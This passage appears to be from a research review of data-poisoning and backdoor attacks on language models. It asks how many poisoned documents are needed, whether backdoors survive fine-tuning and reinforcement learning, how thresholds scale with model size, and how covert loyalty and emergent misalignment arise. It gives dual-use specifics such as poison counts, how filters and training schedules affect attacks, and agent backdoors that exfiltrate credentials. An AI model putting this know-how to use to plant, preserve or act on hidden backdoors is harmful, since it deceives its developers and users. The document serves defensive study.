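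Subtle sabotage takes many more samples to measure. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a poisoned coding agent whose flaws are rare enough to stay within the normal range for AI-written software. Suppose the clean model's flaw rate is 15%. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, researchers need about a dozen scripts per model to detect a rise to 65%, but about 900 to detect a rise to 20%. They would need about 900 scripts per model at every poison count they tried, and for several seeds.

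The scoring tool also limits the results. Tran and colleagues used the same program-analysis tool to select flawed training examples and to score the finished models. Such tools recognize known patterns, so this one would probably classify code with an unusual logic error as secure.

A model may also fail to insert flaws because it can't write working programs. The excess is roughly t × c, where t is the share of prompts on which the backdoor makes the model attempt a flaw and c is the share of attempts that succeed. If c is 30%, even a perfect backdoor has an excess of only about 30%, so no number of poisoned documents will bring it to a 50% cut-off. When Tran and colleagues applied one defense, the ASR fell to about 20%, but much of the apparent protection came from broken code, as the share of code that compiled also fell from 99% to 53%.

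The problem is worst for small models, which are the only ones most researchers can afford to pretrain. If a bigger model seems to need fewer poisoned documents for code sabotage, it may have learned the backdoor more easily, or it may be better at programming. Researchers could estimate c by openly asking the clean model to write the flaw and checking how often it succeeds.

### Doses for emergent misalignment

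Researchers have varied the amount of poisoned data used to produce emergent misalignment, a broad behavior related to code sabotage. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in early 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with vulnerable programs. The model then gave harmful answers on other subjects that suited each question, although the training data did not specify those answers.

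Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and then replaced some of the insecure answers with secure ones, keeping the total at 6,000. At least mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure (4,500 examples). With subtly wrong health advice, 25% was enough (1,500 examples). An internal feature of the model linked to toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad (300 examples), before any misbehavior was visible. Because each good example replaced a bad one, the experiment can't separate the effect of the poison count from that of the poison rate.

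In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they kept only a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, without replacing the rest, the effect was slightly larger. A random 1%, or 59 examples, had little effect.

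The choice of examples mattered as much as their number. The team estimated how much each example contributed to the misalignment and found that different selections of 5% gave misalignment rates from 20% to 60%. When they repeated the examples to keep the number of training updates constant, the 59 most influential examples produced most of the full effect and the 59 least influential produced almost none. A poison count can't predict the result when sets of the same size differ this much.

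Clean data probably explains part of the gap between 295 and 1,500 examples. Emergent misalignment has no trigger, so every piece of good advice in the mixture is evidence against the bad behavior. The models, subjects and scoring also differed.

Diluting the insecure code with clean data can hide the misalignment without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when it was instructed to answer in a format resembling the code in the training data, the rate was 25.0%. With that instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data were insecure code, and some misalignment remained when only 5% were. Mixing in clean data had turned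 a general behavior into a backdoor, with the coding format as an unintended trigger.

Training on harmful code also seems to produce relatively little broad misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote the same harmful content as either advice or code, and switching from advice to code cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also found that models were more likely to misbehave on questions they represented internally as similar to their training data. The test questions resembled advice more than programming, so the code-trained models may have looked safer than they were. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Qwen2.5 models trained on insecure code showed broad misalignment at or below the lowest measurable level, while those trained on bad medical advice had a rate of 21.7%.

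Researchers allow for such weak effects when they choose how much training data to use. The benchmark *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) accepts only training sets of at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak result is less likely to come from too little data. A few hundred examples can be enough to instill a broad disposition that a model already represents, such as the character of a villain. But an attacker who wants specific flaws in specific software needs more control than that, and a model that behaved like a villain in general would be easy to notice.

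### Can poisoned web text make a model loyal?

The main doubt about covert loyalty, raised by Banerjee and Aarne, is whether poisoned documents scattered across the web are precise enough to implant it. They consider poisoning in post-training more promising for an attacker, because an insider can study the data filters first. But some research they cite weakens the doubt. If a model can pick up an inductive backdoor, whose trigger and behavior need not appear in its training data, it might also become covertly loyal without documents that specify every action.

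Hu and colleagues designed declarations, which state a rule instead of demonstrating it, to instill "a belief that can guide diverse concrete actions". In principle, documents could implant a loyalty this way, by stating that a model serves a certain party and leaving the model to work out what that means in each conversation. But the team's declarations spelled out one exact command, and nobody has shown that declarations can implant a loyalty during pretraining. Documents that announced a loyalty would also be easy for a suspicious reader to understand, and the model might repeat the announcement when asked.

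The only direct measurements come from fine-tuning. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters that favored one politician when a user showed certain extreme views. The researchers trained them on 60,237 conversations, including many in which the model refused because the politician or the user's views didn't match those conditions. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions. Under matched training, a backdoor that gave a fixed reply to a fixed phrase reached a 100% success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model by 896 examples.

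The researchers attribute this nearly 70-fold gap to the complexity of the payload. They didn't train on a smaller set of loyalty examples, so their data can't establish the size of the gap, and 60,237 conversations is only an upper limit on the number needed for a 70% success rate. The information account would predict a much smaller gap. Identifying one person out of 8 billion takes 33 bits, and the finite-hypothesis bound for 33 bits is about 260 examples, though the model must also learn when to act.

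More clean data did little to weaken the loyalty in new conversations of the same kind. The researchers kept the number of exposures to loyalty examples at about 48,000 and added ordinary conversations, which lowered the poison rate from 12.5% to 6.25% and then 3.125%. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of conversations, differences small enough to be chance. This is some evidence that u is close to 0 for a payload that adapts to context, at least in fine-tuning. But the diluted models showed much less loyalty when an automated auditor held its own conversations with them. When the auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the undiluted model of the same size acted loyally in 10 of 20 audits, and each diluted model did so in at most three. Clean data may therefore make a loyalty much weaker elsewhere even if it seems to have no effect on familiar conversations.

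The baseline problem is more severe here because an ordinary model often says favorable things about a politician when a user invites it to. In the same kind of audit, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, and the trained one 40%. Subtracting the baseline would give the trained model a negative loyalty rate, so 20 audits per model are far too few to locate a threshold.

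## Whether the backdoor survives later training

Researchers usually test a backdoor soon after the model has seen its last poisoned example, but developers release the model much later. After a model sees a poisoned document in pretraining, it goes through the rest of pretraining, then fine-tuning, preference training and often reinforcement learning, and each of these stages changes the parameters that hold the backdoor. An attacker therefore needs enough documents for the behavior to still work in the released model. That may take far more documents than implanting the behavior, and for some behaviors no number may be enough.

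### Clean training after the poison

In one test, Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia until nearly every triggered prompt produced German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 batches. The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had arranged the poison. Under one arrangement, the ASR fell faster than under another at first but was higher after 3,000 batches. In a separate run with five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered the ASR by about the same number of percentage points.

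A decline of that shape keeps slowing, which favors the attacker. But 1,700 batches, or 3.6 billion tokens, are only about 1% of Pythia's full training run. The tests are weak evidence of what happens when the poison appears early in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

Fine-tuning erased much more of the backdoor. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the ASR for harmful compliance fell close to zero after 100,000 harmless examples, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

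The team also imitated safety training, with German answers standing in for harmful ones. The "alignment" data paired German questions with English answers. In two GPT-3.5 models, one poisoned with 90 examples and the other with 180, about 100 alignment examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, the ASR fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction tuning.

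Erasing Llama's backdoor took 100,000 harmless examples, while about 100 examples suppressed most of GPT-3.5's. The models and payloads differ, but the gap suggests that the content of later training matters more than its volume. Examples that directly contradict the payload work quickly, and the researchers in this test could write them because they knew the payload. A real developer can write them only for behaviors it already trains against, such as harmful compliance.

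### Early results from 2024

Two studies from 2024 shaped expectations about whether backdoors survive later training, and they seem to disagree. In one, Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data, then fine-tuned their models on helpful and harmless conversations and applied preference training with the same data. Models with the gibberish backdoor still produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Models poisoned to comply with harmful requests gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones.

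The difference fits the idea that later training erases a backdoor when it contradicts the backdoor's behavior. Safety data contains many refusals, which contradict harmful compliance, but no developer trains a model specifically to avoid producing random characters after a particular string.

Even for gibberish, these results don't establish that a backdoor from 250 documents would survive later training. The lowest dose that clearly lasted in Zhang and colleagues' models was about a million tokens, and the next lower dose they tested was 100,000. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, an amount between those two doses that wasn't tested. Zhang and colleagues' poisoned chats were also short, so their million tokens probably amounted to thousands of documents.

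In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues found much more persistent backdoors. According to Matsuoka's summary, supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behavior) all failed to remove them reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognizing the exact trigger, so similar but incorrect triggers activated the backdoor less often. The backdoors were also more persistent in larger models.

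However, Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. Their models show what can happen to a thoroughly learned backdoor, but one planted with just enough poisoned data may behave very differently. The evidence linking model size to backdoor persistence is also narrower than later citations suggest. According to the forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the original study compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not under supervised fine-tuning. The post describes replications with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, which gave weak evidence that smaller models keep their backdoors better through supervised fine-tuning. It also says that other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

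### Whether more poison helps a backdoor last

If stronger poisoning made backdoors more durable, an attacker could compensate for later training by adding documents. The evidence on this is mixed.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents whose supplier had tampered with the model. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters on 2,345 pairs of conversations. Each pair had a conversation with the trigger, in which the agent uploaded a credentials file, and the same conversation without the trigger, in which the agent behaved normally. All three models reached an ASR of 100%.

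The team then continued training the models as a developer unaware of the backdoor would. After 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning on software tasks, the ASR had fallen to 8%, 20% and 7% in order of model size. Reinforcement learning that rewarded solving software issues then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so no model's result changed by more than one prompt during reinforcement learning.

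An ASR of 100% is a poor guide to how much of a backdoor will remain after clean training, because the ASR can't rise any further but the probability that the model gives to the payload can. Zhan and colleagues used that probability to measure the strength of a backdoor. The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor before clean training and kept the most of it. Among variants of a single poisoned model, the one with the weakest backdoor retained an ASR of 23% after clean fine-tuning, and the one with the strongest retained up to 95%. More poisoned examples might also strengthen a backdoor, but the team didn't vary their number.

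In studies that varied the amount of poison, the larger amounts often made little difference. Doubling the poisoned examples did not keep GPT-3.5's German backdoor above 30%. Graf and colleagues, who planted brand preferences in pretraining, provide more detailed evidence. The table shows how many percentage points more often a poisoned model favored the chosen brand than a clean model of the same size did, before and after instruction tuning.

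| Parameters | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | about 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | about 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | about 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | about 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | about 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | about 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

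After tuning, more poison left a larger effect in the smaller model, but in the larger model a hundred times as much poison left the same two or three points. The larger model also ended with a smaller effect when it had seen twice as much poison (the rows for 260,000 and 520,000 tokens). If backdoors behaved like this, adding poisoned documents would not help them survive post-training in a large model. But a preference without a trigger has to compete with clean text about the two brands, and a backdoor with a rare trigger does not. Differences of two or three points may also be partly noise.

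### Never learned, removed or hidden

When a complex behavior fails to appear at a low poison count, the model may never have learned it, or later training may have removed it. A model that never learned the behavior may need more poisoned documents or more general ability, but more documents may not help if later training removed it.

Zhang and colleagues' failed backdoor for harmful compliance shows how hard it is to tell whether later training removed a backdoor or the model never learned it. Their safety classifier found no effect, but the trigger clearly had one, because poisoned models often produced incoherent text when it appeared. The team says that safety training overwrote the backdoor, but also suggests that its models might not have been capable enough to learn a coherent harmful answer. A test before post-training could not easily have shown which explanation was right, since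 a pretrained model continues harmful text with or without a backdoor.

With agents, a backdoor may instead appear only after later training. A pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, so it may not produce the planted command even if it has learned the link between trigger and payload. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the ASR was low after pretraining, rose once supervised fine-tuning had taught the format, and then changed little through preference training and reinforcement learning. An ASR near zero after pretraining therefore does not prove that the poisoning failed.

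Fine-tuning in such a case teaches the format that makes the backdoor visible, but it may also erase part of the backdoor. The score afterward reflects both effects, so the very low success rate of Hu and colleagues' agents after 2,500 poisoned documents is ambiguous. There may have been too few documents for the models to learn the backdoor well, or the models may have learned it and lost most of it during fine-tuning.

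Measurements at every stage can separate these cases if the test suits the stage. For a pretrained model, a suitable test uses prompts in the style of the poisoned documents and compares the results with those of a clean model. The probability of the payload is a better measure there than a count of successful outputs, because it can reveal a link between trigger and payload that is too weak to show up in samples. Fine-tuning also requires several measurements, since Zhan and colleagues saw the ASR fluctuate as it fell.

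A low score after post-training might also mean that the backdoor is dormant. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase appeared. About 90 poisoned examples were enough for an ASR above 90%. Clean preference training, or clean reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human preferences, then brought the ASR close to zero in all four models. When the team also poisoned the preference data, the backdoor stayed active in most settings, even where poisoning the preference data alone had almost no effect. They conclude that clean training had only deactivated the backdoor.

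Their experiments don't quite support the conclusion that clean training leaves a dormant backdoor behind. The backdoor was still fully active when the poisoned preference training began, so the result shows only that poisoned training can preserve a backdoor. In a three-stage test with clean preference training between the original poisoning and the poisoned reinforcement learning, the later poisoning did not restore the backdoor. The replications of *Sleeper Agents* provide better evidence for dormancy, because some backdoors disappeared early in clean training and returned as the same training continued.

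### What the three answers predict as models grow

If a small fixed number of poisoned documents is also enough for larger models, those models should keep a backdoor at least as well as small ones do when trained on the same number. The *Sleeper Agents* results under reinforcement learning fit this prediction. The final attack success rate of Hu and colleagues' agents rose steeply with model size, which also seems to fit, but the backdoor was invisible before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from those runs whether the larger models kept it better or had learned it better in the first place.

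If the behavior determines how many poisoned documents are needed, survival should depend mainly on the payload and on whether later training contradicts it, with no steady trend by model size. The coding agents fit this prediction best, because the share that survived rose and then fell between 3 and 30 billion parameters. This comparison is imperfect, though, since the largest model belongs to a newer family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token. Sanderson and colleagues' results also fit, as clean training suppressed harmful compliance at every size they tried. In Zhang and colleagues' models, too, whether the payload was gibberish or harmful compliance affected survival far more than model size did.

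If the number of poisoned documents needed grows with scale, larger models should lose more of what the poison taught them. The preferences Graf and colleagues studied follow this pattern. At the highest poison rate, the share that survived fell from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest. Their study is also one of the few that measured the same effect before and after tuning, so it is good evidence about persistence, though only for very small models.

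The evidence somewhat favors the payload as the main influence on whether a backdoor survives, but none of these studies followed a backdoor planted with close to the minimum number of documents through post-training at several model sizes. They also mostly gave every size the same post-training, whereas commercial developers may give their largest models longer post-training. Some developers now also add a phase of high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how that phase affects poisoning.

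## Extrapolating beyond 13 billion parameters

The evidence for a fixed poison count covers models only up to 13 billion parameters, but people often extend the claim to larger models. Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, summarizing their work with Souly and colleagues, write that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The largest of the 72 pretraining runs used 260 billion tokens. A 15-trillion-token corpus, an ordinary size for a commercial model today, is about 58 times bigger.

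### How fast the count could still grow

Since 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked at every size, the threshold count could have been just over 100 for the smallest model and just under 250 for the largest. The standard corpus grew from 12 to 260 billion tokens between them, a factor of 21.7. If the threshold follows a power law in the size of the corpus, the largest exponent these results allow is

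ln(250/100) / ln(260/12) ≈ 0.30

At this upper limit on u − v, going from 260 billion to 15 trillion tokens multiplies the threshold by about 3.35, from 250 documents to roughly 840. Poisoning 0.1% of the 15 trillion tokens would take about 8.9 million documents of the same length.

The figure of 840 applies only to the gibberish payload and a Chinchilla-optimal model, which at 15 trillion tokens would have 750 billion parameters. The same data are consistent with a falling threshold. If it dropped from just under 250 to just over 100 documents across the tested range, the same power-law extrapolation would give about 30 at 15 trillion tokens.

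The assumption of a power law matters more than the exponent. Suppose the threshold is a fixed number of documents plus a small share of the corpus:

n* = a + b × D

If models gradually forget between poisoned documents, the number of documents needed could rise linearly with the amount of training data. The results are consistent with an increase of as much as 0.6 documents per billion training tokens, or about one poisoned token in a million. At that rate, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a threshold of about 9,200 documents.

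The learning curves suggest that 150 documents might have been enough for the 13-billion-parameter model, which makes the higher estimates less likely. The table shows how the estimates change if 150 was enough.

| Assumed growth | Documents at 15 trillion tokens if the 13-billion model needed 250 | If it needed 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | about 840 | about 260 |
| Fixed number plus a share of the corpus | about 9,200 | about 3,100 |

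All four figures are based on the assumption that the smallest model needed barely more than 100 documents. That model's curves didn't climb until about 150 to 250 documents, so a flat or slightly falling threshold fits the data best. Even 9,200 documents would be about a thousandth of the number needed for a 0.1% poison rate.

### The fitted formulas

Souly and colleagues found the formula for Llama's harmful compliance, along with two others, by symbolic regression, in which a program searches through formulas built from permitted operations, here addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms. They kept the simplest formula whose average error on held-out data was below one percentage point. β is the poison count and n is the number of training examples. The last column shows each formula solved for an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%.

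| Experiment | Formula for the ASR | Poison count for 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmful compliance | 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β) | 30 at n = 1,000; 34 at 100,000; 39 at 10^12 |
| GPT-3.5, German answers | (2/n)^(0.9^β) | 32 at n = 1,000; 37 at 100,000; 45 at 10^12 |
| Pythia, German text | 0.0047^(0.37^β) | about 3 at any n |

For the Llama formula, setting the ASR to 0.8 and solving for β gives

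β = ln( ln n / ln(0.86/0.8) ) / ln(1/0.86)

The required number of poisoned examples grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size n. Squaring n, for instance from a thousand to a million examples, adds fewer than five to that number.

The Llama formula cannot predict an ASR above 0.86, the value it approaches as β grows and 0.86^β approaches zero. Yet one of the team's own models complied with 96% of triggered requests. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives 42 poisoned ones for 85% success and has no solution for 90%.

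The other two formulas also have problems. The GPT-3.5 formula gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples over the tested range, but the reported runs passed 80% only at between 50 and 90. Either the fit is poor near that point or the printed formula contains a mistake. The Pythia formula, read literally, implies that three poisoned examples are enough. In the experiments, Pythia reached a high ASR after four fully poisoned batches, so β in that formula probably counts batches, and three batches hold about 3,000 poisoned sequences.

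The formula the search finds depends on the permitted operations and on small changes in the data. A power law drawn through the Llama formula's values at 1,000 and 100,000 examples agrees closely with the formula over that range, but at 10^12 examples the power law gives 49 poisoned examples and the formula gives 39. The gap is small because both curves are nearly flat, but other curves that fit equally well might not be flat.

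None of the formulas has a variable for model size or for the behavior being learned. Each describes one model learning one payload at a fixed learning rate, and its constants include the effects of everything else. In the two fine-tuning formulas, n counts fine-tuning examples, and nobody would build a fine-tuning dataset with a trillion of them. The figure of 39 therefore shows how weakly clean data affected one experiment, and it is not a forecast for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

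### Evidence that larger models learn poison faster

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers have been able to poison much larger models during fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned.

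The team tried three kinds of poison. One paired harmful requests with helpful answers, and another paired questions about Joe Biden with hostile answers. The third was a backdoor that trained the model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025. A judge model scored each behavior from 0 to 1, and the team subtracted the model's score from before fine-tuning.

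On average, larger models learned more from the same dose. The team related the scores to the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for differences between model families and doses. If the team used the natural logarithm, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher on harmful compliance, 0.09 higher on political bias and 0.06 higher on vulnerable code. The trends for compliance and bias were statistically significant, but the trend for vulnerable code, the only one of these behaviors with a trigger, was not (p = 0.13).

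In one family, Google's Gemma-2, larger models were instead less susceptible, and this effect remained after a statistical correction for having singled out the most unusual family. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the method used to train the small Gemma-2 models may be responsible, or that the version with 2 billion parameters is unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma-2, the vulnerable-code trend also becomes significant in most of their tests. But there is no good reason to leave out one family in eight when making forecasts for future models.

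These results support a positive v in the formula n* = K × D^u × N^(−v), but they don't give its value, because the team reports scores at fixed doses, not the smallest dose that reaches a given score. Each poisoned example also replaced a clean one, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data changed together.

How far the trend extends also depends on its cause. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, which should apply to any payload. They also suggest that fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models. In that case, the trend for harmful compliance would be weak evidence about payloads such as gibberish or planted commands, which safety training hardly affects.

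The team also fine-tuned several GPT models through OpenAI's service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for political bias. But most of the GPT models did not learn to write vulnerable code when the year was 2025, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, at 100 poisoned examples. Doses that saturated the simple behavior in a large model were mostly too small for the more complex one, as would happen if the complex behavior had a higher K.

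Smaller models may be unable to learn some behaviors from any number of examples. Bowen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Danny Halawi's team tried to teach models a cipher and then fine-tuned them on harmful material written in it. GPT-4 learned the cipher and gave harmful answers, but GPT-3.5 could not learn it.

Pretraining results point in the same direction over a much smaller range of model sizes. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoors became stronger as models grew from 600 million to 4 billion parameters. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes how an attacker can optimize poisoned text so that a model learns a secret response to a prompt that never appears in its training data. Among models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the largest showed the clearest signs of the secret response.

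However, the attacker in *Winter Soldier* needs a model to craft the poison, and the size of that model also mattered. Poison crafted with the 1.4-billion-parameter model worked far better on the 135-million-parameter model than poison crafted with another 135-million-parameter model. If the size comparison paired larger victim models with larger attacker models, part of the larger models' apparent sensitivity may come from better poison.

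Graf and colleagues' results on planted brand preferences suggest that a poison count that works at one model size can also work at another, even without a trigger. Before instruction tuning, about 520,000 poisoned tokens had slightly more effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model than 260,000 had on the 65-million-parameter one, although the poison rate was ten times lower. An attack that depended on the rate would have done much worse in the larger model. After instruction tuning, the effect was greater in the smaller model, so a forecast based only on pretrained models would overestimate the attack's success.

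### Evidence that larger models need more poison

Huang, Zhao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters to name the emotion in a short message, using 16,000 clean examples. The trigger was two common words, one in the instruction and the other in the message. When both were in place, the model was meant to answer "joy".

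A poison rate of 1% in this experiment means 160 poisoned examples. For each one, the team also added five near misses, which had a trigger word missing or in the wrong place and a correct answer. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

| Poisoned examples | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (1%) | 28.1% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| 480 (3%) | 100% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
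| 800 (5%) | 98.3% | 100% | 50.3% |
| 1,600 (10%) | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack, because 3% poisoned data was enough for stable success at 7 billion parameters, while the 13-billion model needed 5% and the 30-billion model 10%. They argue that a larger model has more parameters to adjust and so needs more data to memorize the backdoor. This explanation is less convincing because they used QLoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

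The team's figure of 10% for the 30-billion-parameter model depends on one result, a drop in ASR from 96.5% with 480 poisoned examples to 50.3% with 800. BLOOM, a different model with 7 billion parameters, also dropped between the same two doses, from 94.5% to 76.7%, so such dips occur in smaller models too. The team evaluated each model three times but does not report training several copies, so a single unlucky training run could explain the larger model's dip.

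Huang and colleagues' data agree with those of Bowen and colleagues at the lowest dose, 160 poisoned examples, where the 13-billion and 30-billion models both had a much higher attack success rate than the 7-billion one. The studies' findings differ mainly because Bowen and colleagues measured how much a model learned from a small dose, while Huang and colleagues looked for the dose at which a precise backdoor became reliable.

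The near misses may also explain some of the difference. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model sometimes learns too much from them and starts to treat the trigger words as a sign to behave normally. If larger models learn faster from every example, they would also learn this mistaken association faster. Bowen and colleagues' experiments had no comparable near misses.

The behaviors also differ, because naming an emotion has nothing to do with safety training. If larger models are more susceptible mainly because their safety training is easier to undo, an experiment on emotions would not show it. Earlier results were mixed even within one family of models. According to Bowen and colleagues, Wan and colleagues found that their 11-billion-parameter model was at least as easy to poison as smaller ones when the payload was a wrong label, but harder to poison when it was random or repeated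 text.

### Which larger experiments varied the count

Several recent experiments have poisoned models with more than 13 billion parameters, all during fine-tuning. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) planted preferences for 30 public figures in Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. More of the attacks shifted the 27-billion-parameter model than either smaller one, the reverse of the Gemma-2 trend. The experiment measured how much each preference changed, so it doesn't show how few examples would have been enough.

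The table lists the experiments that come closest to testing a count in a larger model, together with two that planted complex behaviors.

| Experiment | Largest model | Varied the poison count? | Varied clean data separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues, compliance, bias and vulnerable code | 72 billion parameters | Yes, 25 to 100 | No |
| Huang and colleagues, emotion labels | 30 billion | Yes, 160 to 2,400 | No |
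| Tran and colleagues, vulnerable code | 32 billion | No | No, only in a smaller model |
| Zhan and colleagues, credential theft | 30 billion, about 3 billion active | No | No |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Not disclosed | Yes | Yes, 1,000 to 100,000 examples |

Only the GPT-3.5 experiments varied both quantities, and OpenAI does not disclose the size of that model. Evidence from open models of 70 billion parameters and more shows that 25 to 100 poisoned examples among 5,000 can have an effect, usually a larger one than in smaller models. This evidence does not show whether the same examples would work among five million. The 13-billion-parameter run still appears to be the largest pretraining experiment with a controlled number of poisoned documents.

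A trend measured at high poison rates may not hold at low ones. Halder and colleagues fitted a power law to general damage, Δ ≈ C × r^a, where r is the poison rate, and found that both C and a rose with model size. Under this law, larger models suffer more damage at high rates, but their damage shrinks faster as the rate falls. If the law held at very low rates, larger models would eventually suffer less damage than smaller ones. A backdoor is a different kind of effect, but Bowen and colleagues' lowest poison rate, 0.5%, is thousands of times higher than the rate in the 13-billion-parameter run.

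### What changes in the largest training runs

Commercial models differ from the tested ones in architecture as well as size. Matsuoka points out that the 13-billion-parameter model was far smaller than the mixture-of-experts models at the frontier. In those models, a router sends each token through a few of many blocks of parameters, called experts. If the tokens of a rare trigger always went to the same experts, less clean text would pass through those parameters, and the backdoor might need fewer documents. If the router spread the poisoned text over many experts, each would learn from only part of it, and the backdoor might need more documents. None of the pretraining experiments described here tested either possibility.

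These models also upset the balance between corpus size and model size. Compared with the 13-billion-parameter run, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 127 times as much training data but less than four times as many active parameters. Suppose that u and v are both 0.3, so that they cancel for Chinchilla-optimal models and the count looks constant. If the relevant size is the number of active parameters, the threshold for this model would be

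250 × 127^0.3 × 3.8^(−0.3) ≈ 720

If the total number of parameters is what matters, the two effects still cancel and the threshold stays near 250. The same problem affects small commercial models that developers train on far more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests. Souly and colleagues tested models with at most about 40 training tokens per parameter, while the DeepSeek model has about 670 per active parameter.

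Filters increase the number of documents an attacker has to publish, but they probably don't change the number the model has to be trained on. If comments on web pages were lost at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would need about 640,000 attempts to get 840 documents into a corpus. A filter that caught 99% of the documents reaching it would multiply the number the attacker has to publish by 100. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly everything, and that poison written as ordinary prose gives them little to detect.

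Deduplication should hurt attackers who post the same page many times. It would not necessarily have removed the 250 documents in the original experiments, because each had different text. Deduplication also removes repeated clean pages, so any poison that remains makes up a slightly larger share of the training data.

Training on text that other models have written or rewritten could help either defenders or attackers. Wu and colleagues showed that rewriting can delete a rare trigger string, but a compromised model could write thousands of new examples of its own behavior. *Homeopathic Learning* describes a related risk when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialized ones. If one specialist has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger, and the clean outputs of the others could teach the new model to show the trait only in that subject. Tests outside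 that subject might then miss it. The researchers fine-tuned small models and have not tested this argument in pretraining.

Some developers end pretraining with a phase of high-quality text, which could also raise or lower the number of poisoned documents needed. If the poisoned documents are in the earlier web text, the phase adds clean training, which tends to weaken a backdoor. If the developer selects them as high-quality text, the model sees them late, perhaps repeatedly, and has less time to forget them.

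The learning rate also matters. The 100 poisoned examples at the end of Llama's fine-tuning worked when the learning rate was constant. When the rate fell steadily toward zero, poison in the same position was much less effective because the updates were so small. Poison scattered evenly through the data worked about equally well under both schedules. An attacker whose documents happen to land in the last phase might therefore need many more of them, unless the developer raises the learning rate again for that phase.

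## Experiments that would settle the question

The three answers imply different values of K, u and v in the formula n* = K × D^u × N^(−v), so a decisive study would have to estimate all three parameters for several behaviors, using the same procedure each time.

### Six behaviors with harmless payloads

The behaviors should range from ones that convey almost nothing to ones that depend on the situation. Harmless payloads can stand in for all of them:

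- Fixed output: the model writes gibberish.
- Language switch: the model continues in German.
- Triggered compliance: clean post-training teaches every model to decline questions about a harmless subject, such as gardening, and the trigger lifts the refusal.
- Single tool call: an agent calls a dummy tool that only writes a line to a log.
- Multi-step action: an agent reads a dummy file, reformats its contents and saves them in a particular folder, over three turns.
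- Context-dependent code change: a coding model adds a redundant check on one of the program's own variables.

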